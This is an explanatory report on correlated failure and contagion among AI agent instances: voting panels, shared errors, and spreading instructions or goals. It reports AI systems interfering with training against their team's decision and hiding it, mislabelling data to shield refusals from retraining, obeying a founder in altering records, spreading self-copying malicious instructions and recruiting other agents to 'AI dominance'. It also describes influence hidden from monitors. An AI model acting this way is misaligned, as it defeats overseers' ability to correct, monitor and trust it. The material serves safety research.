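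Faults can also spread between agents while the group is deciding. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised subagent can pass on malicious intent through the trust between agents until it compromises a whole network. In the example of seven independent agents, at least one is faulty on nearly 7% of decisions. If that agent could always compromise two others before the vote, the group would exceed its limit on nearly 7% of decisions instead of 3 in 100,000. An operator can reduce this risk by having reviewers vote without reading one another's arguments. But they all still have to read the proposal, and an instruction planted there could reach them all at once.

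### Agents that never vote

The 3f + 1 bound applies only to members that decide something jointly, and Reid and colleagues found that most organisations' agents do separate jobs. The bound therefore does not show that a population of AI instances is safe as long as less than a third of it is misaligned. If one of the ten or so misaligned instances in the earlier example of 10,000 has permission to delete a customer database, it can do so without the agreement of the 9,990 or so aligned instances.

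An operator can require a panel of instances to approve each dangerous action by vote. Seven reviewers drawn at random from that population would include three or more misaligned ones about once in 29 million draws if failures are independent, and about once in 10,000 if a tenth of failures have a common cause. Both rates are lower than the risk of trusting one instance, which would be misaligned one time in 1,000. But a panel protects only against the actions it reviews, and an agent may be able to do harm through many small steps that each fall below the threshold for review.

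### Honest agents that disagree

Majority voting works in ordinary computer systems because all the working processors produce the same output from the same input. Lamport and colleagues state this as an assumption, and language models don't satisfy it. Two well-behaved instances can describe the same plan in different words or reach different verdicts. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) found that groups of instances can fail to agree on a single number even with no faulty member. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports that they can also fail with few enough faulty members to satisfy the 3f + 1 bound.

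This variation makes attacks harder to detect. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, used a model to represent each answer as a direction in space, so that the angle between two answers measures how much they differ. They tried to exclude answers more than 0.65 radians from the centre of the group, but a tenth of the honest answers lay more than 0.99 radians away. Attacks that kept the expected verdict and corrupted only the reasoning typically lay between 0.58 and 0.85 radians away, so no cutoff could admit the honest answers and exclude the attacks. When they made the agents use a stricter output format, honest variation shrank twentyfold and the attacks stood out. An operator who wants a meaningful vote should therefore ask narrow questions with fixed answer formats.

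Disagreement among honest members can also let a few dishonest ones decide the outcome. Xu and colleagues found such a case in their own protocol. Eight honest agents split five to three over whether there was enough evidence to decide a claim, two dishonest agents joined the three, and the published tie-break rule turned the 5–5 tie into a certified verdict for the honest minority's position. They fixed this by requiring a margin of at least one vote. Lamport and colleagues were not much troubled by close votes, because if loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "neither decision could be called bad". That may be true of attack and retreat, but deleting the only backup of a database can be a bad decision even when honest reviewers are evenly divided, since half of them may have misunderstood what the backup is for.

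The honest reviewers may also all be wrong at once. In what He and Yu call the honest quorum problem, every member follows the voting rules, signs only one vote and approves a harmful action. They prove that no rule based only on counting votes can prevent this, because a harmless action could have received the same votes.

### Protocols for language models

People who design voting protocols for language models accept much of this criticism and try to recover part of the guarantee. He and Yu keep the limit f on members that may do anything, and add two more quantities. Let e be the largest number of other members that might approve the same harmful action, and u the number that might fail to approve a good one. If an action needs q approvals, then

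- q > f + e stops a harmful action from passing,
- q > (n + f)/2 stops two conflicting decisions from both passing, and
- q ≤ n − f − u lets a good action pass.

When e and u are zero, these conditions reduce to the classical bound. He and Yu illustrate them with invented figures for seven reviewers, one of which may be Byzantine. For seven copies of one model, they set e = 5 and u = 2. Safety then requires all seven approvals, but a good action is guaranteed only four, so no value of q works. For a mixed group, they set e = 2 and u = 1, and a threshold of five satisfies all three conditions.

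The case for mixing models therefore depends on whether mixing lowers e. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype that reviews changes to cloud systems. An agent submits a proposed change with a record of the evidence behind it. Reviewers from several model families, in roles such as security auditor or database administrator, vote on the change but cannot carry it out. Reviewers with better track records get more weight, and some roles carry a veto. A separate program executes the change only if the signed votes match both the change and the evidence.

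He and Yu tested it on 120 synthetic unsafe changes, running each five times. The mixed group approved 0.3% of them, compared with 18.5% for a single agent reviewing its own proposal and 21.0% for a group of copies of one model. The mixed group also rejected 3.1% of safe changes. A review by a panel of seven took about four seconds and cost about eight cents, which is cheap for checking an action that could destroy a database.

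The comparison with the single-model group probably exaggerates the benefit of mixing models, because that group used a compact model while the mixed group could draw on two frontier models. In a better comparison, He and Yu removed only the diversity requirements, and unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 6.9%. The rate was 8.4% in a simulation where the reviewers' failures were fully correlated. Mixing seems to help considerably, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

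Weighted voting is harder to defend against a misaligned member. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, criticise schemes that weight answers by each agent's stated confidence, since a lying agent can always claim to be certain. In their protocol, each agent scores the answers it receives and discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the assumed limit on the number of bad neighbours. The protocol still depends on that limit, and they designed it for questions with a checkable right answer. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, have a separate group of evaluators score every answer and combine their scores by the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A minority of extreme scores can move this point only a limited distance. Jo and Park assume that most evaluators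 are honest and that honest answers vary within a known range.

Other schemes weight votes by reputation, which would reward a persistently misaligned instance for behaving well until an opportunity worth taking came along. By then, it would have an excellent record and extra voting weight.

Checking evidence looks like the strongest of the three remedies, because it adds information from outside the voters. He and Yu prove that a group needs something besides agreement to guarantee a correct decision, such as an automatic check, a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a justified limit on false approvals. For example, a test that restores a backup gives the same result whether or not the reviewers share weights. Recording the reviewers' reasons is a much weaker remedy. Xu and colleagues prove that, for the same strength of guarantee, certifying the reasoning along with the verdict makes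 a vote no safer than certifying the verdict alone.

Nobody has proved a limit on e for real language models. He and Yu outline how to estimate it from trial decisions with known answers, but they have not done so for real models, and they claim no mathematical guarantee that approved actions are safe. They warn that a few hundred examples are too few to show that only one approval in a million is harmful. Models from different companies may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. An estimate also stops being valid when a model, prompt or tool changes, and He and Yu suggest renewing it every 30 days even if nothing changes.

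Their prototype also tested reviewers that were trying to judge correctly. A persistently misaligned model might review honestly during the trials and approve harmful actions later. If several reviewers ran on that model, the estimate of e could be too low by up to the number of those reviewers, and the trials would not reveal the error.

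## Experiments on whether instances fail together

Reviewers can outvote a bad decision only if most of them don't share the mistake behind it. The same problem arises in N-version programming, a method from 1978 in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority output is used. The method assumes that the teams won't make the same mistakes.

### Programs written separately

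Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two universities wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and was told not to discuss it with the others. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

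Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. The gap is far wider for groups of three or more, which failed together on 704 of the million inputs. Independent failures at the rates Knight and Leveson list would produce less than one. No more than eight versions failed on any input, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time, but a vote among three could go wrong if two failed together.

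About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. For example, some students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. If so, the task is a common cause of failure even for programmers who have nothing else in common.

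The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers who wrote it had less than a year of outside programming experience. Butler and Finelli argue in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could justify assuming failures are independent in life-critical software, because the failure rates that matter are too low to measure.

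*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The researchers gave the 1980s specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' agents.

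Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible panel of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a panel. Of the 17,296 panels, 11,844 never failed, and the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, close to the worst panel's 419. Voting therefore removed nearly all the mistakes that only one program in a panel made, but it gave almost no protection when two members shared the geometry mistake.

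### Wrong answers that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of over 350 language models. For each pair of models, it took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. This excludes agreement on correct answers. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same developer agreed a few percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

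Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which shows how pairwise agreement can affect a larger group. Twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy directly. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so high agreement alone proves little. Their measure, CAPA, is

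(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected figure is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. A value of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. The calculation uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers don't count as opposites. By this measure too, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

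They then had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy, so an AI reviewer can miss an error because it would have made the same one. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

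*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between copies of one model and mixtures of models. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Rewording the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits, where an operator would most want a second opinion.

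It is unsettled whether progress makes models from different companies fail more alike. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models fail in ways less like those of other models, which conflicts with the two earlier studies. Part of the explanation may be that they recorded which tests a program failed, while the earlier studies compared the wrong answers themselves. Answer keys can also contain errors, so two strong models that agree on an answer marked wrong may both be right.

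It is also unclear how well shared wrong answers predict shared misconduct. A wrong answer usually reflects a gap in the model's knowledge, whereas a misaligned instance acts knowingly. Two models could share a false belief about chemistry and differ completely in their willingness to break a rule, so the relevant evidence for misconduct is what instances choose to do. The results are more directly relevant to oversight, since a reviewer can cause harm just by missing something.

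### Agents that make the same choices

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes trials in which many agents built on one model worked side by side. In one trial, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same name, although the possible names are practically unlimited. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

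The same uniformity did harm when agents had to share something. Agents that managed job queues on a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone betrays, the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. No agent needed to be misaligned for this to happen, since each made a choice that might have worked if the others had chosen differently.

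These are examples rather than measurements. Anthropic gives no rate for most of them and ran no comparison group of people or of a mix of models. It expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. That seems right for agents working for separate customers, but less so for subagents that one coding agent starts from the same instructions.

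### How often one model misbehaves

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each model through each simulated workplace scenario 20 times in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog. An AI auditor played the other characters, and another model classified what the tested model had done.

In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company, and its team has decided on a training run that the agent objected to on ethical grounds. Lynch and colleagues counted how often it interfered without permission. In another, the founder of a failing company asks the model to help hide a payment to himself, and they counted how often it altered company records. In the last, the model finds evidence that a company has published a misleading safety result, and they counted unauthorised leaks to outsiders.

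| Model | Interfered with training (of 20) | Altered records (of 20) | Leaked (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The record-tampering is obedience to a dishonest user rather than defiance, so it is a different fault from the other two. In most cases of interference, the model told the team what it had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs, and the only other model to hide it was Kimi K2.6, in one run.

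The rates depend heavily on the scenario. Suppose the three scenarios were equally common and all three behaviours counted as misbehaviour. DeepSeek V4's average rate, p, would then be 48%, which describes none of the scenarios well. The correlation between two instances that face the same scenario is the variance of the model's rates across scenarios divided by p(1 − p), or about 0.6. A correlation of 0.01 was enough to make a hundred simultaneous failures a practical concern in a population of 10,000. But if each instance drew its scenario separately, the correlation would be zero, even with the same model and average rate. A company that puts a thousand agents on one difficult job therefore faces a much greater risk of joint failure than one whose thousand agents do unrelated jobs.

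That calculation exaggerates what would happen in an ordinary workload. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that provoke misbehaviour and refined them using particular models, so the rates show that a behaviour recurs but don't measure how common it is in real use.

Instances in the same situation didn't always act the same way. GPT-5.5 altered the founder's records in 13 of 20 runs, but in some runs of that scenario it refused to continue, and in others it warned the investors from the founder's laptop. Instances that split like this would interfere with one another. Gemini's sabotage had a more consistent aim, but its methods varied, so a monitor that looked for one method would have missed runs that used another.

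### What a low average can hide

A model with a low average failure rate may still fail in nearly every run of certain scenarios. If it misbehaves in 3% of runs overall, it might carry the same 3% risk in every scenario, or it might always misbehave in 3% of scenarios and never in the rest. Lynch and colleagues found that rates swung from one scenario to another, which suggests at least some clustering of this kind. To measure it, testers have to run each scenario many times and publish a separate rate for each. Even 20 clean runs of a scenario are consistent with a failure rate of about 14%.

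A single sentence in the prompt can move a model from one cluster to another. Lynch and colleagues had models label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on moral grounds, such as a request to help maintain a system of political surveillance. The label recorded only whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, so the correct answer was "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls. When the prompt said the opposite label would be used that way, it gave the wrong label in 3%. In their written reasoning, some models acknowledged the refusal and then mislabelled it to protect it. In a real deployment, the sentence would be in standing instructions that every instance reads.

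Five different Claude models mislabelled between 62% and 86% of the transcripts under the original warning, whereas GPT-5.5 did so in 11% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1%. This result measures shared misconduct more directly than any count of wrong test answers. It also suggests that an operator gains little by replacing a reviewer with a different model from the same company if both were taught the same values. The comparison between companies is weaker than it looks, because the transcripts concerned causes that Claude models tend to defend, and other models may protect causes that nobody tested. Stricter labelling rules reduced the Claude rates to between 7% and 23%, partly because several models declined to give a label, which their guidelines allow.

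Suspicion of being in a test may be another common cause. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of that suspicion raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7%. If good behaviour in a test depends partly on recognising the test, that shared cause of good behaviour could be missing from every deployed instance at once.

### Training as a common cause

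Instances of a model respond alike because they come from the same training. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in this process make a trait more common.

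Slight pressure during training can make a rare trait nearly universal across instances. Suppose a trait shows up in one run in 10,000, which would look like random variation between instances, and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.1. The trait would show up in 58% of runs after 100 steps and in more than 99% after 150.

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking (working out what the grader rewards and aiming for that). Training reinforces a task-specific trick only when that kind of task comes up, but it can reinforce reward-seeking on nearly every task. *Physics of RL* finds in a toy model that enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at first. This would be awkward for developers, who vary training tasks to make a model more generally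 capable. More varied training could also turn a fault that appears only in some contexts into a persistent one.

Traits can also pass from one model to the next, because developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, its teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a Google DeepMind research update, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two traits of a Gemini model largely to its teacher: confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of training prompts removed both traits, but deleting those prompts did not. A newer model that reviews an older one may therefore have inherited the fault it is supposed to catch.

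Separate training runs can produce quite different models, though. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained one small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own rewards. The resulting models ranged from one that claimed human feelings to one that praised its own answers as perfect, but each was largely consistent across questions. This was a toy project with an unusual reward, and ordinary training constrains a model far more. But if larger models behave similarly, a company running 10,000 instances of one model has seen the result of only one training run, so good behaviour in 9,999 of them is weak evidence about what another run would have produced.

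## Experiments on whether one agent can mislead or convert others

Good behaviour in 9,999 instances is also less reassuring if the ten-thousandth can change how the others act. A faulty agent can spoil a group's joint answer even while the others try to get it right. It can also get other agents to pass on a harmful instruction, or change their goals so that they keep working towards its goal after it has gone. A spoiled answer does harm only if someone acts on it, whereas a spreading instruction or goal makes the misaligned fraction grow. Researchers have tested all three effects by planting a faulty agent in a group and observing the others.

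### Groups with planted faulty agents

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported that groups of seven language models often reach the right answer even when six members are malicious, although the classical theorem allows for only two. Across several network layouts, the groups got 70% to 90% of school maths problems right. On safety questions, the figure ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the layout.

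The malicious agents, however, were weaker models rather than deliberate liars, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. The ten questions for each task were ones that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. Unlike a saboteur, a weak model can correct itself after reading a better solution. The experiment therefore shows that one good agent can correct six mistaken ones, but it is not evidence against the theorem's limit on traitors.

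Zheng and colleagues then added a rule by which each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. Lee and colleagues tested this rule with one liar that always claimed complete confidence and six honest agents, four running GPT-5 and two running a weaker model. With every agent connected to every other, average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69% to 14%, and the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%. The rule was more at fault than the models, because it required the agents to copy the liar. When each agent scored its neighbours' answers itself, average accuracy stayed at about 69%.

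Groups can also fail to agree when no agent is trying to mislead them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, agents had to settle on one number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer any of their starting numbers. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without a faulty agent ended in a valid agreement, and groups of 16 did worse than groups of four (33.3% against 46.6%). Adding even one saboteur to eight honest agents made success much rarer. When groups failed, they almost always ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad number. The models were small, and the larger of the two reached agreement 67% of the time against 16% for the smaller, so these rates probably understate what stronger models can do. Failing to agree is fairly safe when a panel has to approve a dangerous action, because the action does not go ahead, but it is dangerous when the panel has to agree to shut something down.

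The same paper cites *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025), which studied a mixture of agents, an arrangement that combines the answers of several models. The study found that a single deceptive agent was enough to cancel the gain from using a group.

Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in the tasks. Any agent that can follow the working can check a sum, so one correct agent can persuade six wrong ones. Agents have no way to check an arbitrary number, and often have little to go on when checking a judgement about safety. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their maths scores varied little between network layouts, but their safety scores were 90% when the one strong agent sat at the centre of a star-shaped network and 10% when a weak agent did. The decisions an operator most wants a panel to review, such as whether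 a change to a production system is wise, are more like the safety questions than the sums.

*Corrupting Ties* (2026) found a similar effect of position. In a star-shaped network, bias planted in the central agent spread to the agents around it, shifting their decisions by about 27% on the paper's measure. Bias planted in one, two or three of the four outer agents barely changed the central agent's final decision. Bias spread less in networks where most agents could talk to one another, perhaps because each agent also heard from many unbiased ones. More connections therefore don't always give a faulty agent more influence, although they would if each contact worked separately.

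### Agents that trust a liar

Anthropic tested whether an agent can detect a liar when it has enough evidence to do so. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict the others, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 85%.

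Newer models did better at this, but the test was easy in one respect, because an agent that lies at a fixed rate leaves a record of contradictions. A misaligned instance that waits for its best opportunity would leave no such record until it acted.

Making agents more suspicious makes it harder for honest agents to work together. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split between individual members. A group could succeed only if its members shared what they alone knew and the others believed them. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An agent that discounts claims made by only one member is harder to deceive, but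 it will also ignore a lone member who is telling the truth. In the number-picking experiment, telling agents that there might be saboteurs when there were none cut the larger model's rate of valid agreement from 75% to 59%.

### Instructions that agents pass on

A lie can stop with the agents that receive it, but an instruction that includes a request to repeat it can spread further. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this spread as an epidemic. The instruction spreads only if there is a channel between two agents and the recipient acts on it, and these two conditions correspond to the two factors in the reproduction number R. The agents' weights don't change, so resetting a session removes the instruction, but the new session can pick it up again.

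*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was among the first studies of prompts that copy themselves from one agent to another. Labelling messages written by agents slowed the spread, according to a summary in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026).

*Agent Smith* (2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs, all running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text. One manipulated image in one agent's memory was enough to make almost all of them behave harmfully, and the number affected grew exponentially. If each agent has one partner per round, that number can at most double each time, so reaching a million takes at least 20 rounds. Because all the agents had the same weights, the spread was all-or-nothing, which makes an average R misleading. The set-up was close to a worst case, since few operators let every agent talk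 to random others.

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* also found that harmful instructions spread several steps from one compromised agent. The defences included giving the agents general safety instructions and false memories of having handled such a message safely. These defences reduced the spread, but the agents also tended to work together less well.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the best comparison of more recent models. In its experiment, an agent carrying an instruction exchanged messages with a fresh agent. Both then lost the conversation and kept only their files, and the new carrier met another fresh agent. The instructions ranged from saving an advert for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. An automated search refined the wording of the instructions and kept the versions that spread best.

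The first carrier converted its partner 61% of the time. Of the later carriers, 88% had saved the instruction in the file that holds their standing orders, and they passed it on in 55% of meetings. The other 12% had saved it elsewhere and passed it on in only 17%. The overall rate for later carriers was therefore about 50%, so R, the average number of agents each carrier converts, would exceed 1 if each carrier met more than two agents that did not yet have the instruction. Preventing agents from editing their own standing orders would remove the more effective route.

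Susceptibility varied widely between models:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 never passed an instruction on. Even as the first carrier, it deleted the instruction and warned its partner.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its standing orders were blank.
- GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

General capability was therefore a poor guide to a model's susceptibility. The search had tuned most of the messages against Haiku, which might have made other models look safer than they are. But Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to tune harmless instructions against Sonnet 4.6 and failed. In a mixed population, an instruction might spread among instances of one model but not to instances of another.

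### Changing what other agents aim at

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested whether a goal can spread between agents. They set up teams of six coding agents that shared a task list. In each team, one agent's starting prompt committed it to a cause and told it to recruit the others, which it could do only by sending messages. Two of the causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, were harmless. The others were world dominance by one country and AI dominance over humans. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if its own memory file contained clear advocacy for the cause at the end.

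The harmless causes spread in almost every model. AI dominance spread in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Although Haiku and GPT-5.4 rejected this openly hostile goal, both would pass on harmful instructions in the other experiment, probably because those instructions presented the harmful action as useful housekeeping. A misaligned instance that wanted help would have good reason to disguise its requests in the same way.

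In the Gemini teams, converted agents dropped their coding work, wrote manifestos and discussed how to shut out colleagues who had not joined. They planned this with each other as well as with the original recruiter. Few went beyond planning, and agents tried to contact the surrounding cloud system in only one of 20 trials. The converts expressed new aims in their writing but did little real damage in the 30 turns they had.

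Indirect contact weakened the spread, and few agents converted when the recruiter could reach only one teammate, who in turn could reach the rest. In chains of up to ten meetings, messages often kept spreading after losing their original meaning. One about American dominance became a note about how much agents depend on their operating system, and another about AI supremacy became advice to wait until humans set a goal. The messages that kept their meaning usually included instructions to copy them word for word, which should make them easier for a monitor to find.

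A short warning was the most effective defence. In the paired meetings, Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to the fresh agents' standing orders, which made those agents almost completely immune, even to messages refined to overcome the warning. Many warned agents also persuaded the carrier to delete its instruction. Agents with work to do spread the message less than idle ones, mostly because they forgot to pass it on. The researchers also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread messages this way but no sign that any had gone far.

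The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from these results that the risk is easy to mitigate for now. That seems right for messages that openly ask to be copied, which are the kind the warning describes, but a misaligned agent might only ask for help with what looks like an ordinary task. The tests were also short, and the agents started in nearly empty workspaces. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that spread between agents may be the only way to reach an agent with special permissions deep inside a company. Once many agents carry a message, the operator may have to reset most of them at once to keep the rest from converting them again.

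Reminding agents of their original instructions seems to work less well than warning them. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) had models play repeated games in which selfish moves benefit the player who makes them and hurt the group. Models with ordinary prompts drifted towards antisocial behaviour, and repeating the prompt often made the drift worse. Reinforcing traits that the model had shown before the game worked better.

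Persuasion may also be stronger when it is tailored. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one agent identified a belief that mattered to another agent and one that did not, then tried to make that agent's views more extreme. It succeeded with both, but had a stronger effect on the belief that mattered. The messages in the earlier experiment were not tailored to individual agents, so the warned agents' immunity may not hold against an agent that studies its target first.

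### Small minorities that tip a group

R describes spread in which a single contact can be enough. Agents may also follow the majority, in which case dissenters have no effect until there are enough of them to tip the group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that, for some pairs of opinions, committed agents could tip a population of 50 or more while making up less than 10% of it. The population could then stay misaligned after the committed agents withdrew.

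In a group of 50 agents, fewer than 10% means at most four. If one instance in 1,000 is misaligned and failures are independent, about one in 4.5 million random groups of 50 will contain four or more misaligned agents. But a common cause, such as a bad file that four members of a team read, could produce four misaligned agents at any time. Tipping therefore adds little to the risk from independent failures but a good deal to the risk from correlated ones.

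Removing the committed agents is not enough if the group stays misaligned without them. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) presents a way to test which pieces of shared information sustain a dangerous group decision, so that an operator can intervene on them.

It is unclear how much a group's structure matters for this kind of influence. In simulated organisations of AI agents, Anthropic found that structure affected the results only by changing the proportion of agents with adversarial prompts. In the star-network experiments, however, an agent's position had a large effect. Operators therefore can't yet assume that a misaligned 5% of agents is equally dangerous wherever those agents sit in the organisation.

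### Influence through hidden associations

A monitor that reads messages could in principle catch everything described so far. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of influence that no reader would notice. Language models have arbitrary associations between unrelated things, so a model that is told to favour a certain three-digit number may also start to favour lions. The researchers told the first of six agents to like such a number and to share its enthusiasm. Each agent then talked only to the next in line. The researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal and excluded the few conversations that had mentioned the animal associated with the number.

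With numbers linked to lions, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as the unprompted model, and the sixth 3.1 times as often. Part of this increase came from talking about any numbers. Compared with when random numbers were used, the first agent named lions about 20 times as often and the sixth twice as often. Only three of the ten animals tested still showed a clear difference by the sixth agent.

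The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed between the two by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. A prompt that openly asked for misaligned answers lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

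These were small, older models, and the influence faded with distance. The influence also depends on associations specific to one model, so an agent running a different model should not pick it up. For now this looks like a minor risk, but checking the content of messages would miss it.

### A violent agent in a simulated town

Most of these experiments lasted a few exchanges, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues at the company CoordX watched a group of agents for two or three simulated days. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which ten agents work, talk, vote and can commit crimes such as theft, intimidation and arson. Every agent ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because Grok agents had been the most violent in the original simulation.

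One agent, Anchor, committed 90% of the crimes in the second of the four studies, 86% in the third and all 71 in the fourth. In the third study, any victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere in town, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, and offenders later attacked the agents that had reported them.

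Anchor's prompt explains much of this. It told the agent to "manufacture productive conflict", and a penalty did not change the prompt. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model misaligned in some other way would respond to penalties. It still suggests that an operator who finds a misaligned instance should stop it or remove its access rather than rely on penalties.

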